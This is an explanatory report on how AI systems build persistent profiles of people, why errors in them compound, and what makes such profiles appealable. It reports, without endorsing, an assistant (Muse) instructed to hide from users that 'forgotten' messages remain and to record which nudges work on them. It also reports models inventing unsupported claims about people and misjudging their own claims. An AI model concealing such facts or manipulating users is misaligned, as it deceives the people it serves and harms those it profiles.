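# Continuous AI assessment of people and persistent profiles that cannot be appealed

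## What is a persistent profile, and when can it not be appealed?

Continuous AI assessment means that an automated system evaluates the same person repeatedly and keeps the earlier results. Credit bureaus have long worked roughly this way, and exam proctoring software, delivery platforms, recruiters and AI assistants with a memory now do versions of it. A persistent profile is the set of observations, inferences, flags and scores that the system keeps about one person for reuse in later assessments or decisions. *Screening & Scoring*, an overview by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, describes organisations scoring people in settings from hiring and tenancy to public benefits, child welfare and bail, often without notice. Here, the assessor is the system together with the organisation that runs it, whether the system is a scoring formula, a trained model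 or a language model. The assessed person is whoever the record is about.

### From a delivery to a suspension

Petra, an invented courier, delivers meals for an app. One evening a customer on a large housing estate reports that dinner never came. Petra had left it at the side entrance, as the customer had asked in a note, and somebody else took it. When she pressed "delivered", her phone was 140 metres from the pin on the map, because the pin marks the middle of the estate and the entrance is at the edge.

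The company's system records a complaint, a time and a distance. These are observations, or records of what happened, and all are accurate. From them the system infers that Petra probably marked an order as delivered without delivering it. An inference is what the assessor concludes from the observations, and this one is wrong. Her fraud score rises from 8 to 55 out of 100. The company stores the score with a flag that reads "suspected false delivery". A flag is a mark that a person may have done something wrong or poses a risk. Three months later the company deletes the location data to save space but keeps the flag.

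Then a restaurant forgets to pack a drink, and the customer complains. If the courier had a clean account, the system would refund the drink and take no further action. But Petra's account has a flag, which the system uses in the new assessment, a practice called carry-forward. Her score reaches 83, and the company suspends accounts that score above 80 and withholds the week's pay.

The chain runs from observation to inference, score, storage, reuse and decision. The only mistake about Petra's honesty was in the inference. Every later step worked as designed, so a check of the suspension alone would confirm that her score was above 80 and find nothing wrong. Her score could also have risen without a new complaint if the company had retrained its model on other couriers' data. Drift is a change like this, which comes from the assessor, its data or its surroundings rather than from the person.

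### What persistence adds

A one-off automated decision uses the facts of the moment and leaves nothing behind that affects the next one, though it can still go badly wrong. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Keats Citron describes a Colorado benefits system that issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and payment calculations after its launch in 2004, many of them because programmers had mistranslated the eligibility rules into code. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% to 7.4% within a year or so. Faults like these are hard to find, and Colorado spent years looking, but once someone fixes a wrong rule, the next calculation is right for everybody. The error about Petra is stored in her own file, so even if the company replaced its entire fraud model, the new model would still treat "suspected false delivery" as a fact about her.

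A profile also differs from a plain record of events. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, separates administrative records from intelligence records. Administrative records arise from a transaction, and the person usually supplied the facts or could watch someone gather them. Intelligence records consist largely of what informants and investigators report, and they circulate among organisations that judge people. The committee's examples are security clearance files, police investigative files and consumer credit reports. (Statistical records, the remaining type, should never affect an individual.) Petra's delivery log is an administrative record, while her flag is much closer to an intelligence record. The company keeps both in the same account, where a busy employee may well mistake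 one for the other. The committee wanted special safeguards for systems that blur the types in this way.

### How many flags are false

Petra's flag is a false flag, meaning a flag on someone who did not do what they were flagged for. Even with a good detector, the number of false flags depends heavily on the base rate, or how common the targeted behavior is.

Suppose the company runs 10,000 checks and 100 of them involve fraud. The system catches 80 of those. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 honest ones, which makes 99. Of 179 flags, then, 99 are false, or 55%. The system has classified 9,881 of the 10,000 checks correctly and the company can truthfully advertise 98.8% accuracy. (A system that never flagged anybody would score 99%.)

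In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of frauds the system catches and *f* the share of honest checks it wrongly flags, the false share of all flags is *f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*). With the same detector and different amounts of fraud:

| Frauds per 10,000 checks | Frauds caught | Honest checks flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 10% |
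| 100 | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 93% |

The bottom row shows what usually happens when an assessor looks for something rare. Citron cites press reports that errors in the data matching behind the US "No Fly" list mislabelled about 1,500 airline travellers a week as terrorists. Hardly any passengers are terrorists, so even a small error rate in the matching would produce far more false matches than true ones.

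Continuous assessment makes matters worse because it checks the same honest person many times. At a 1% false-flag rate, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a hundred checks, which might be a fortnight's deliveries, is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. In practice the errors probably aren't independent. A badly placed map pin, for example, will cause false flags for whoever delivers to that estate. The false flags therefore fall on fewer couriers, but some of them get several, and the repeats look like corroboration to anyone reading the file.

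At such odds, a flag justifies looking at a delivery again but is a poor reason to suspend anyone. The company may never learn this from its own data, because if it suspends flagged couriers, it doesn't see the honest deliveries they would have gone on to make. This is called the selective labels problem, where outcomes are visible only for people the assessor accepted.

### Where the worry comes from

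In 1965 a committee of American social scientists proposed a national data centre to preserve federal statistics, then scattered over some 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and open them to researchers. Kraus (2013) recounts in *Statistical Dèjá Vu* that much of the public saw a plan for secret government dossiers. At hearings in 1966, quoted by Holt in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, Representative Cornelius Gallagher objected that "the computer neither forgives nor forgets". The government gave up the data centre, but according to Lauer in *Database Panic*, the hearings had also shown that private credit bureaus already held files on the American public. The first computerised bureau had opened in Los Angeles in 1965. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in October 1970. While the bill was pending, Cardon (1970)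 summarised its aims for the Federal Reserve's governors in *Request for Board's report on Fair Credit Reporting Act*: accurate and current reports, limited to relevant material and to readers with a legitimate need, and a chance for people to correct errors. In its draft reply, the Board admitted that "impersonal procedures may produce personal tragedies" and urged Congress to let some other agency write the rules. In 1973 a committee of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare set out five principles of fair information practice: no record system should be secret; people should be able to find out what a record holds and how organisations use it; they should be able to stop its use for a new purpose without their consent; they should be able to correct it; and whoever keeps it must make sure it is reliable enough for its use and guard against misuse. These principles influenced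 the Privacy Act of 1974. Holt, following the historian Margaret O'Mara, thinks the reformers of that period made a harmful choice when they demanded openness about data instead of limits on collecting it, and restricted government but not private industry. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, however, did regulate one private industry, credit reporting.

Citron's 2008 article shifted attention from the files kept on people to the decisions made about them. She argued that automated systems make general rules and judge individual cases at the same time, without the separate safeguards that US administrative law has for each. Some systems gave no notice, and others kept no audit trail to show which facts and rules had produced a result. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended this argument to private scores. They proposed different protections for gathering data, calculating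 a score, passing it on and using it, from a right to dispute the data to licences and audits for scoring systems in employment, insurance and health care. They pointed out that credit law lets people dispute their history but does not make a bureau reveal how it turns that history into a score. They had some evidence that scores needed checking, because in a study of 500,000 files, 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three main bureaus. They also warned that a score can bring about what it predicts, since a poor one raises the price of credit and so makes default more likely.

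### Six tests

The 1973 safeguards contain most of what an appeal requires, and Citron's work supplies much of the rest. These requirements can be stated as six questions.

1. Can the person learn that the profile exists? HEW's committee wanted every organisation to publish a yearly notice of each system it ran, including the sources of its data and how long it kept them. Petra knows she has an account. Until the suspension she has no idea that it carries a fraud score.

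2. Can the person see what is in it? A 1971 newspaper article, *U.S. moves to curb prying*, tells of two women who needed insurance for a business deal. The Retail Credit Company of Atlanta, which held 45 million files, advised the insurer against them on the strength of neighbours' gossip about their morals. None of the neighbours claimed to have seen anything. The insurer refused the policy, and the women had no way to find out why.

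3. Can the person learn how the profile produced the result? If Petra sees only the words "suspected false delivery", she won't think to send a photograph of the side entrance. She needs to know about the 140 metres. Companies do have a reason for holding back here, since an account of what trips a fraud detector also helps the next fraudster avoid it. That reason covers thresholds and weights fairly well. It is much weaker for the facts of her own delivery.

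4. Can the person put evidence to someone with the power to change the entry? To contest a record is to argue that it is wrong and ask for a change. Recourse is another matter: it takes the present decision as correct and concerns what the person can do to get a better result next time. Advice to Petra to "maintain a high completion rate" is recourse, and useless to someone who completed the delivery. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks for accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. Even a formal hearing can fall short of that, because, as Citron observed, hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right, and expert testimony to the contrary costs more than the courts' usual cost-benefit test is likely to allow.

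5. Does the correction reach everyone who uses the entry? This is correction propagation, and it has to cover copies, other organisations and any score computed from the faulty entry, such as Petra's 83. HEW's committee would have required a log of every access to the data and every recipient. Without one, the company can't know whom to tell. Where the two sides still disagreed, the person's objection was to travel with the data.

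6. Does the entry lapse in time? The retention period is how long an assessor may store an entry or count it against someone. The 1973 safeguards called for removing data from computer-accessible files once they were no longer timely. This test helps people who did what the flag alleges as well as people who didn't but could never prove it.

The first three questions are about whether people can discover a mistake, the next two about whether they can contest it, and the last about whether it eventually stops affecting them. This report calls an assessor "aligned" if it serves its stated purpose and people can discover its mistakes, contest them and eventually be free of their effects. How far the law secures any of this is a separate question.

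A profile is unappealable to the degree that it fails these tests, and few fail all of them completely. The "No Fly" list, as Citron described it in 2008, came close because travellers never learned why the system had picked them out, had no assured means of clearing their names, and could be detained at every later flight. An American credit file does much better, since people can inspect it, dispute entries and add a note of their own (how well disputes work is a separate question), but the formula behind the score stays secret. Platforms like Petra's could fall anywhere in between. Hers might nominally pass the fourth test by offering an appeal form, but route it to an agent who can read the flag and has no authority to remove it.

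Partial failures also compound, because a correction has to pass each of the first five tests in turn. Suppose, generously, that four in five of the wrongly flagged people who reach each test get past it. Then about a third (0.8^5) get a correction that reaches everyone who uses the entry. That is 32 of the 99 people falsely flagged in the earlier calculation. The other 67 have to wait for the entry to expire, if it ever does.

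## How do AI systems form a judgement of a person and carry it forward?

How hard an error is to remove depends a good deal on where the assessor keeps its earlier judgements. A points scorecard recalculates a score from a file of events. A flag counter triggers action once there are enough flags. A language model with a memory writes notes about a person in ordinary sentences and rereads them later. Real systems often mix these designs. Petra's delivery company, for example, stored both a score and a flag.

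### A points scorecard

A lender might start everyone at 600 points, subtract 60 for each missed payment on file and 10 for each credit application in the past year, and add 5 for each year since the person opened their oldest account. Someone with one missed payment, three applications and eight years of history would score 600 − 60 − 30 + 40 = 550.

The lender stores the file and recalculates the score each time it needs one, so it has no reason to keep a score of 550. If the missed payment turns out to be a bank's mistake and the bank deletes it, the next score will be 610.

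Earlier judgements can still affect the score through the file. Suppose the lender refuses anyone below 560. The person with 550 then applies to two more lenders, and each application lowers the score by 10 points, leaving it at 530. The file records these applications but not the refusal that led to them. When the bank deletes the missed payment, the score rises to 590, and it stays 20 points lower than it would otherwise be until the extra applications are a year old.

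### A flag counter

*Employment*, a page of European Commission guidance on the EU's AI Act, gives the example of an online platform for self-employed tutors. Its system combines student ratings, lesson completion rates and punctuality logs into a performance score. The system suspends a tutor for a month if the score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and permanently closes the account if low ratings persist for another review period.

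A platform like this can recompute the score every week and store only the number of consecutive weeks below 4, so earlier judgements affect the new one through that count. A tutor who scores 3.9 after two low weeks is suspended for a month, while a colleague who scores 3.9 after a good week keeps teaching. The count does not record how low each score was, so three weeks at 3.9 bring a suspension, but two weeks at 1.0 followed by one at 4.0 do not. If the platform later removes an unfair rating that had pulled one of the three weeks below 4, somebody still has to reset the count and lift the suspension.

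Some systems judge people without such a threshold. The Commission also describes a scheduler that ranks workers for every shift, using their punctuality, no-shows and customer ratings, and lowers the priority of anyone who declines a "priority offer". Low-ranked workers get less important shifts, and possibly fewer, which presumably leaves them fewer chances to improve their figures.

### Notes written by a language model

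*DeepTutor* (2026) describes a tutoring system that starts with an initial profile of the learner and no record of past sessions. Before each session, the software adds excerpts from the profile and from past sessions to the text that the model works from. After the session, it converts the exchange into a structured record and updates the memory. Such a memory can contain quite personal information. *AIM* (2026), a proposal for memory that several AI agents can use, lists a student's problem areas, dyslexia accommodations, exam stress and maths anxiety among the things a tutoring agent might remember.

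Suppose a tutor of this kind works with Leena, a fourteen-year-old. In the first session she skips questions 7 and 9, the hardest on the sheet, because their diagrams won't load on her tablet. The skips are observations, and the model saves an inference from them as a note: "avoids hard questions". It saves nothing about the diagrams, which Leena never mentioned.

A week later the model sets Leena a difficult equation, and she types nothing for fifty seconds. She could be stuck, bored, or working it out on paper. The software searches the memory for anything relevant and finds the note. Given this note, the model treats her silence as avoidance and offers an easier question, which she gets right. The model then saves another note: "still avoids hard questions, responds well to easier ones".

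The file now appears to record avoidance on two occasions, but the pause suggests avoidance only to a reader who already believes the earlier note. Leena was halfway to the answer when the easier question replaced the one she was working on, so the transcript can't show her progress.

The system stores earlier judgements as sentences, perhaps with the transcripts behind them. The model reads these alongside the new evidence and interprets them afresh for each case, with no fixed weight. A lender can state exactly how much a missed payment counts against a borrower. Nobody can do that for a note such as "avoids hard questions", which might strongly affect the assessment in one session but not in the next. Deleting the note also doesn't undo its influence on later notes, which stay in the profile.

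Developers have worked on the related problem of outdated records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting memory, warns that a tutor will teach badly if it assumes a student never loses a skill once mastered. One system in the survey, TASA, therefore applies a forgetting curve, which gradually lowers its estimate of old skills. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) argues that language models don't maintain an accurate, explicit picture of what a student knows over time, which older predictive learner models try to do. Forgetting curves and predictive learner models suit skills, because Leena's next exercise will test whether she still knows fractions. A remark about her character won't be tested unless somebody designs a test, such as giving her a hard question and waiting.

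### Do models score the same material the same way twice?

If a model's reading of the same evidence varied at random, a note like Leena's would depend partly on luck. Recent measurements are fairly reassuring. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) had a range of AI models rate the same résumés three times and measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the ratings are identical. Three models reached 0.90 or more, most of the others fell between 0.75 and 0.90, one was only moderately consistent, and two were poor. In several cases, a model's ranking of the résumés was more stable than its scores. This instability would hardly affect an employer who interviews the ten best applicants, but one who rejects everybody below a fixed score could turn down a résumé that would pass if the same model rated it again.

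*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) tested a model on comments from 11,020 fans. The model predicted each fan's rating of the experience three times, with no memory of its earlier predictions. All three predictions were identical for 80.9% of the fans, and nearly all the rest differed by a single point, but the predictions agreed with the fans' actual ratings only 67% of the time. Repeating an assessment is therefore a poor way to check it, because a model that misreads a comment will usually misread it the same way each time.

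Some of these steady errors favour one kind of writing over another. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two models' grades had correlations of only about 0.32 and 0.34 with human grades, and that both models marked essays down for informal or non-native phrasing. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that scores changed by less than a point on average between runs, and that the preference for certain models' writing held whatever the candidate's quality. A steady error is probably worse for the person than a random one, because applying again doesn't help.

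An assessor that marks down clumsy phrasing may be right to do so, depending on its purpose. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) points out that clear communication may be one of the skills an employer wants to measure in an automated job interview. A fair test of an assessor's stability has to change the wording of an answer without changing its meaning. As a further check for exams, *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends scoring the same set of answers in every period, so that a change in the model, such as a new version, isn't mistaken for a change in the students.

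### What an earlier verdict does to the next one

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier score affects how a model grades a text. Eight language models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the model saw only the task, the text and the marking guide. In another, it was also told that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and what score an earlier grader had given. That score was a random number below 4. A control condition mentioned only the revision. Across 192,000 gradings in total, seven of the eight models gave lower marks when they saw the made-up score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B's scores hardly changed.

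One could defend the models here. They had no way of knowing that the score was random, and a sensible grader who learns that a colleague gave a 2 might well look harder for faults. But a sensible grader would also care whether the colleague gave a 1 or a 3.9. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing text, the average fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when an earlier score was present, and the size of that score made almost no difference. The model seems to have responded to the existence of a bad mark, much as the tutoring platform's counter does. (The researchers can't separate the score from the attempt number next to it, so the attempt number may have done some of the work.)

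Their other experiment, which is closer to an appeal, used 441 marketing messages that people had classified as compliant, drifting towards a violation, or prohibited. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it judged the messages without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when it could see it. A human or AI reviewer who reads the earlier verdict before the evidence may likewise correct fewer errors.

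Telling the model to ignore the earlier verdict gave mixed results. On messages that the older model had classified correctly, a planted wrong label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%, and a warning to disregard such information removed the loss. On a grading task, the same warning didn't reduce the shift, and an instruction to reason step by step increased it from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant history out. These tests used AI-written texts and marketing messages, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the exact figures may not apply to judgements of people. The mechanism probably applies, because a note about Leena reaches the model as the old score did, as a line of text beside the new material.

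To leave out irrelevant memories, an assistant has to recognize them. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, found that assistants often bring in stored preferences that have nothing to do with the request and then misunderstand what the user wants. Their method, which reasons about whether a memory applies before using it, fixed 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a large commercial assistant. It would help Leena less, because the note about hard questions is false but still plainly relevant to a hard question.

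### How accurate are the notes?

In 2023 Staab and colleagues showed that language models could work out facts such as a writer's location or income from Reddit comments. Personality is harder to work out. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that compared models' estimates of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, with people's own questionnaire answers. The correlations were 0.29 to 0.33 for Facebook posts and about 0.25 to 0.40 for other written text.

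A correlation *r* of that size gives real information about a group but very little about one person. If the estimates and the true scores are jointly normally distributed, a model that places someone in the upper half for a trait is right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. That is 60% at *r* = 0.3 and 63% at *r* = 0.4, compared with 50% for guessing. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) reports that evaluations had relied largely on synthetic or crowd-annotated data, so accuracy in ordinary conversation could be even lower.

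Models also make claims about people without evidence. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented person, typically a job and a hobby or two, and set them six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the person's flat. A separate model sorted 143,616 claims from the answers by what they were based on. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims rested on a stereotype or on nothing. A human annotator checked 400 of the claims and agreed with the sorting model 95% of the time on whether a claim belonged in that group.

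These tasks practically require invention, because nobody can describe a flat from three facts without making something up. The share of unsupported claims was 58% for the flat and 27% for the present. When the researchers asked the models only to list what they could infer and link each item to its evidence, the error rate was under 5%. So the models can separate evidence from guesswork when the task requires it. The danger is that a system saves a guess from a chatty answer and a later session treats it as a fact. It is also unsafe to choose a model based on its own ratings of its claims. Qwen3-8B rated only 13% of its claims as unsupported, the lowest share among the 12 models, but the outside judge put the share at 49%, the highest.

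In a pilot, Sun and colleagues also let the models keep a memory over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. It recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one person and kept the entry after that person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. No model withdrew an inference in response to a later remark that contradicted it. The pilot used only two invented people, and the models had instructions to retain earlier entries, so this is weak evidence about what models do by default. But a developer could easily write the same instruction into a product.

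Users might catch such errors if they could read the notes. Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin as saying that the original plan for an early Bing memory feature was to let people see and edit their profiles. After users objected to entries like "Has narcissistic tendencies", the team "had to hide it". Given the accuracy figures above, many of them may have been right to object.

### Profiles of people who never signed up

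In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can read a user's email and act on their behalf. Meta (2026) promised that Muse would remember useful details, such as friends' dietary restrictions before a dinner party. On 6 October TIME reported in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), based on the assistant's internal instructions, that every hour Muse updates pages on the user and on people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read, including people who don't use Muse. The pages cover how the user met each contact, their shared interests and disputes, and "tensions and alliances" in the group. Muse also infers goals that users have never stated and records which kinds of nudge work on them.

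A Meta spokesperson didn't dispute the findings. The company said that Muse remembers what matters to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share", and that users decide how much access it gets and can tell it to forget things. It also says that it doesn't share the data with its advertising system or with other people's agents, although Muse does pass on general lessons after removing names. Users can open and export the files, which Bing's users couldn't do. But when a user tells Muse to forget something, the original message may stay in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to mention this.

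The instructions show what Meta designed Muse to record, but not how accurate the pages are. There is no report of anyone using the pages to refuse someone a job or a loan, but they could still affect people in smaller ways, since Muse plans dinners, drafts emails and negotiates for its user. If Muse misread a joke between its user and a friend and recorded it as a dispute, the user could find the entry and delete it, but the friend, who has no account, would have to learn that the page exists and then ask the user to delete the entry.

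## Why does one mistake keep affecting later assessments?

Petra's company made one mistake about her one evening, and it cost her a week's pay three months later. Four mechanisms can make a mistake last that long or longer. False flags accumulate when a system keeps checking the same person. An old score feeds into the new one. People whom the system has refused can't produce the evidence that would clear them. And other organisations may rely on the same faulty entry.

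### More checks, more false flags

If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest courier, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* checks is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That chance passes 50% at 69 checks and reaches 63% at 100 and 95% at 300. A better detector only delays this. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, the chance reaches 63% after 1,000 checks.

The company might suspend couriers only at the second flag. This helps for a while. After 100 checks, 26% of honest couriers have two or more false flags, but after 300 checks, or about six weeks of deliveries, 80% do. This happens because the company counts flags without accounting for how many deliveries each courier has made. An honest courier should expect three false flags in 300 checks, so two is slightly better than average.

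Correlated errors concentrate false flags on fewer people. For example, exam software might have a camera that keeps losing certain faces in poor light, so that it wrongly flags 2% of candidates in half of their checks and never flags anyone else. The average rate is still 1%, and 100 checks still produce an average of one false flag per candidate. But 98% of candidates have none, and the other 2% have about fifty each. Most people will think the software works perfectly, and the few who complain will have files full of flags.

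Correlated errors also make a second flag weaker evidence. The detector from the earlier example flags 80% of cheats' deliveries and 1% of honest couriers' deliveries. If one courier in a hundred is a cheat, one flagged delivery means a 45% chance that the courier is a cheat. If a courier makes two deliveries and both are flagged, the chance rises to over 98%, provided the errors are independent. But if a misplaced map pin causes the false flags and both deliveries went to the same estate, a second false flag was certain to follow the first. The chance is then 39%, lower than after one flag, because an honest courier flagged once at that estate would always be flagged again, while a cheat would avoid the second flag one time in five. Somebody has to check the delivery locations to tell these cases apart, but Petra's company deleted them.

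### The old score inside the new one

A simple way to carry a score forward is a running average:

*s*ₜ = λ*s*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)*x*ₜ

Here *s*ₜ is this week's score, *x*ₜ is the score that this week's evidence would give by itself, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the past. The false complaint raised Petra's score from 8 to 55. The error is the gap between her actual score and what it would have been without the complaint. It starts at 47 points and shrinks by a factor of λ each week. With λ = 0.9, it halves in about 6.6 weeks (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9). That seems tolerable, and averaging is sensible when a single week's evidence is noisy.

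The calculation assumes, however, that whoever judges the new evidence doesn't know the old score. Often they do. An employee opens the account and sees a 55, or a language model reads last month's note. Suppose that a share β of the old score leaks into the new judgement, so that *x*ₜ = *y*ₜ + β*s*ₜ₋₁, where *y*ₜ depends only on the new evidence. Substituting this into the first equation gives

*s*ₜ = [λ + (1 − λ)β]*s*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)*y*ₜ

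The error now shrinks by the factor in square brackets, which is larger than λ. At β = 0.5 the factor is 0.95, and the half-life doubles to about 13.5 weeks. At β = 1 the factor is 1, so the error never fades.

Petra's second complaint, about the missing drink, came after 13 weeks. For the table, we assume that it added 28 points and that her score would otherwise have stayed at 8.

| β | Weekly persistence | Half-life (weeks) | Error left after 13 weeks | Score after the missing drink |
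|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 6.6 | 12 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 13.5 | 24 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 69 | 41 | 77 |
| 1 | 1.00 | never halves | 47 | 83 |

Her score passes 80 only in the last row, where she is suspended. Her company's flag worked like β = 1, since it still counted in full after three months. In the middle rows the old score counts twice, because it is part of the average and also affects how the new evidence is read. The designers may know only about the first effect. A company with λ = 0.9 could be badly wrong when it tells its couriers, in good faith, that half the effect of any bad week disappears within seven weeks.

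A bad earlier score can lower later assessments by a fixed amount, whatever its size, for as long as it is visible. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, the size of the earlier score hardly affected GPT-4.1's assessments. With a fixed penalty like this, the error under the running average settles at the size of the penalty. Letting the old score fade gradually won't help in that case, but hiding it will.

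Such loops can be hard to notice. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that affect what they predict, reports that when a model's predictions are fed back into it, the effects may show only after it has run for some time. These effects can also outlast a correction. If the company deletes the false complaint but keeps the stored score, the error stays in the score until somebody recalculates it for every week since the complaint.

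### Refused people produce no evidence

All these half-lives hold only if new evidence keeps arriving. Each honest delivery would lower Petra's score a little, but once the company suspends her, she can't make deliveries and no new evidence arrives.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. The defendants with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, and nobody can easily check how a different rule would have treated the people in jail. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points to new statistical methods for this problem. It still arises because the data for judging a new system come from decisions made under the old one.

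If the delivery company suspends all 179 couriers flagged in the earlier example, the 99 honest ones can't show that they were honest. But when the system misses a cheat, meals keep disappearing and the company finds out. The people who tune the system therefore learn about the cheats it misses but not the honest couriers it flags, which gives them reason to make it stricter.

Bad luck can have the same effect as a false flag. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a hiring platform where the first few recruiters happen to scroll past someone's profile. The platform treats this as a sign of low quality and stops showing it. Computer scientists study such cases as "multi-armed bandit" problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and learns only about the one they play. Suppose a worker would do well in 80% of jobs but fails in the first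 two, which happens 4% of the time. An employer who always picks the person with the best record so far will prefer anybody with a 60% success rate and will never discover the mistake.

One known remedy, the upper confidence bound method, ranks each option by the best value it could plausibly have, which favours people about whom little is known. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of one large company's hiring data in which this method chose a more diverse group than ranking by estimated quality did. They worry that users won't accept a worse choice now to help the platform learn, though they note that most big platforms experiment to some extent.

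### Retraining on accepted people only

A company that suspects its model is wrong will usually retrain it on newer data. The theory of performative prediction deals with cases where the model has influenced those data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) starts from the kind of self-fulfilling credit score that Citron and Pasquale had warned about. If a bank retrains its model after charging risky-looking borrowers more, the new model learns from defaults that the bank helped cause.

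Their simplest example involves a biased coin, but it also applies to lending. Suppose that 70% of one group and 30% of another repay when the bank treats everybody alike, and that acting on a prediction moves a group's rate from that starting point further away from 50%, by a fifth of the distance between the predicted rate and 50%. Once the bank acts on predictions of 70% and 30%, the rates become 74% and 26%. It retrains the model, and they become 74.8% and 25.2%. They eventually settle at 75% and 25%, where retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. The model's predictions are accurate, but the bank created 10 points of the 50-point gap by acting on them.

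Retraining is guaranteed to reach a stable model if the measure of error is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point) and smooth, and people don't react too strongly to changes in the model. Their reactions are weak enough if ε*L*/γ < 1, where ε is how strongly people react, *L* is how smooth the error measure is (smaller means smoother) and γ is how steeply the bowl curves. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee disappears if any of these conditions fails. However, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes recent work showing that a random mixture of models can be close to stable no matter how people react. A stable model isn't necessarily a good one, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges on a stable model that has higher error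 in use than any other model.

The convergence result also assumes that the bank learns the outcomes of everyone, including people it turned down. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops this assumption and shows that retraining only on accepted people can end arbitrarily far from the stable model. The proof is an example small enough to check by hand, given here with couriers in place of loan applicants.

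Every courier is honest. Nine in ten deliver to housing estates (*x* = −1) and the rest to houses (*x* = 1). The company gives each courier the score θ*x*, where θ is between 0 and some maximum *B*, and keeps those who score zero or more. It converts the score to a probability of honesty, 1 / (1 + e^(−θ*x*)). The two groups get opposite scores, so this crude model can't rate both highly. With data on everybody, the best choice is θ = 0, which gives all couriers a probability of 50% and keeps them all.

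If the company starts with θ even slightly above zero, the estate couriers score below zero and lose their accounts. The remaining data contain only house couriers, all honest. A higher θ always fits these data better, so retraining sets θ to *B*, and the next round produces the same data and the same θ. If *B* is 3, the model gives house couriers a 95% probability of honesty and estate couriers 5%, yet it appears very accurate on the company's own data.

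The company's answer can be "arbitrarily far" from the right one because the distance between them is *B*, the whole permitted range, and *B* can be as large as one likes. Nobody in the example reacts to the model, so missing outcomes are enough to cause the failure. The result depends on a fixed cut-off with no randomness, and the example uses a model too simple to fit the facts. The formal statement covers only one round of retraining, although further rounds change nothing in this example. The result proves that retraining on accepted people can fail completely, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

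Valdrighi and colleagues' lending simulation, based on US credit-score data, produced a less extreme result. After 400 rounds, retraining only on accepted applicants led to a model further from the stable one than the researchers' own method did. A method that reused data from earlier rounds performed almost identically to using accepted applicants alone. The researchers' own method includes refused applicants. It assumes a range of possible repayment probabilities for each one, narrows that range using similar applicants whom the lender accepted, and plans for the worst case within it. This requires knowing how much repayment can differ between similar people, which can't be learned from accepted applicants when the cut-off is fixed. In one experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small group accepted at random.

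Petra's company could do something similar by letting 18 of its 179 flagged couriers, chosen at random, keep working under closer checks. About ten of them would probably turn out to be honest. The company would keep some eight cheats for a few more weeks, but it would get its first evidence that roughly half its flags are false.

### One faulty entry, many deciders

Petra could also apply to another delivery company. Suppose there are five, and each wrongly refuses one honest applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, all five will refuse only one honest applicant in 100,000. If they all buy the same fraud score, all five will refuse the same one in ten.

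Creel and Hellman call systems that judge people uniformly across a whole sector "algorithmic leviathans". They argue that a single employer who uses a poor selection rule doesn't thereby wrong the people it turns away, but that the same rule used across a whole sector can shut someone out of work altogether, and that this needs a justification. Their concern extends to any individual the system consistently misjudges, whether or not that person belongs to a group that discrimination law protects.

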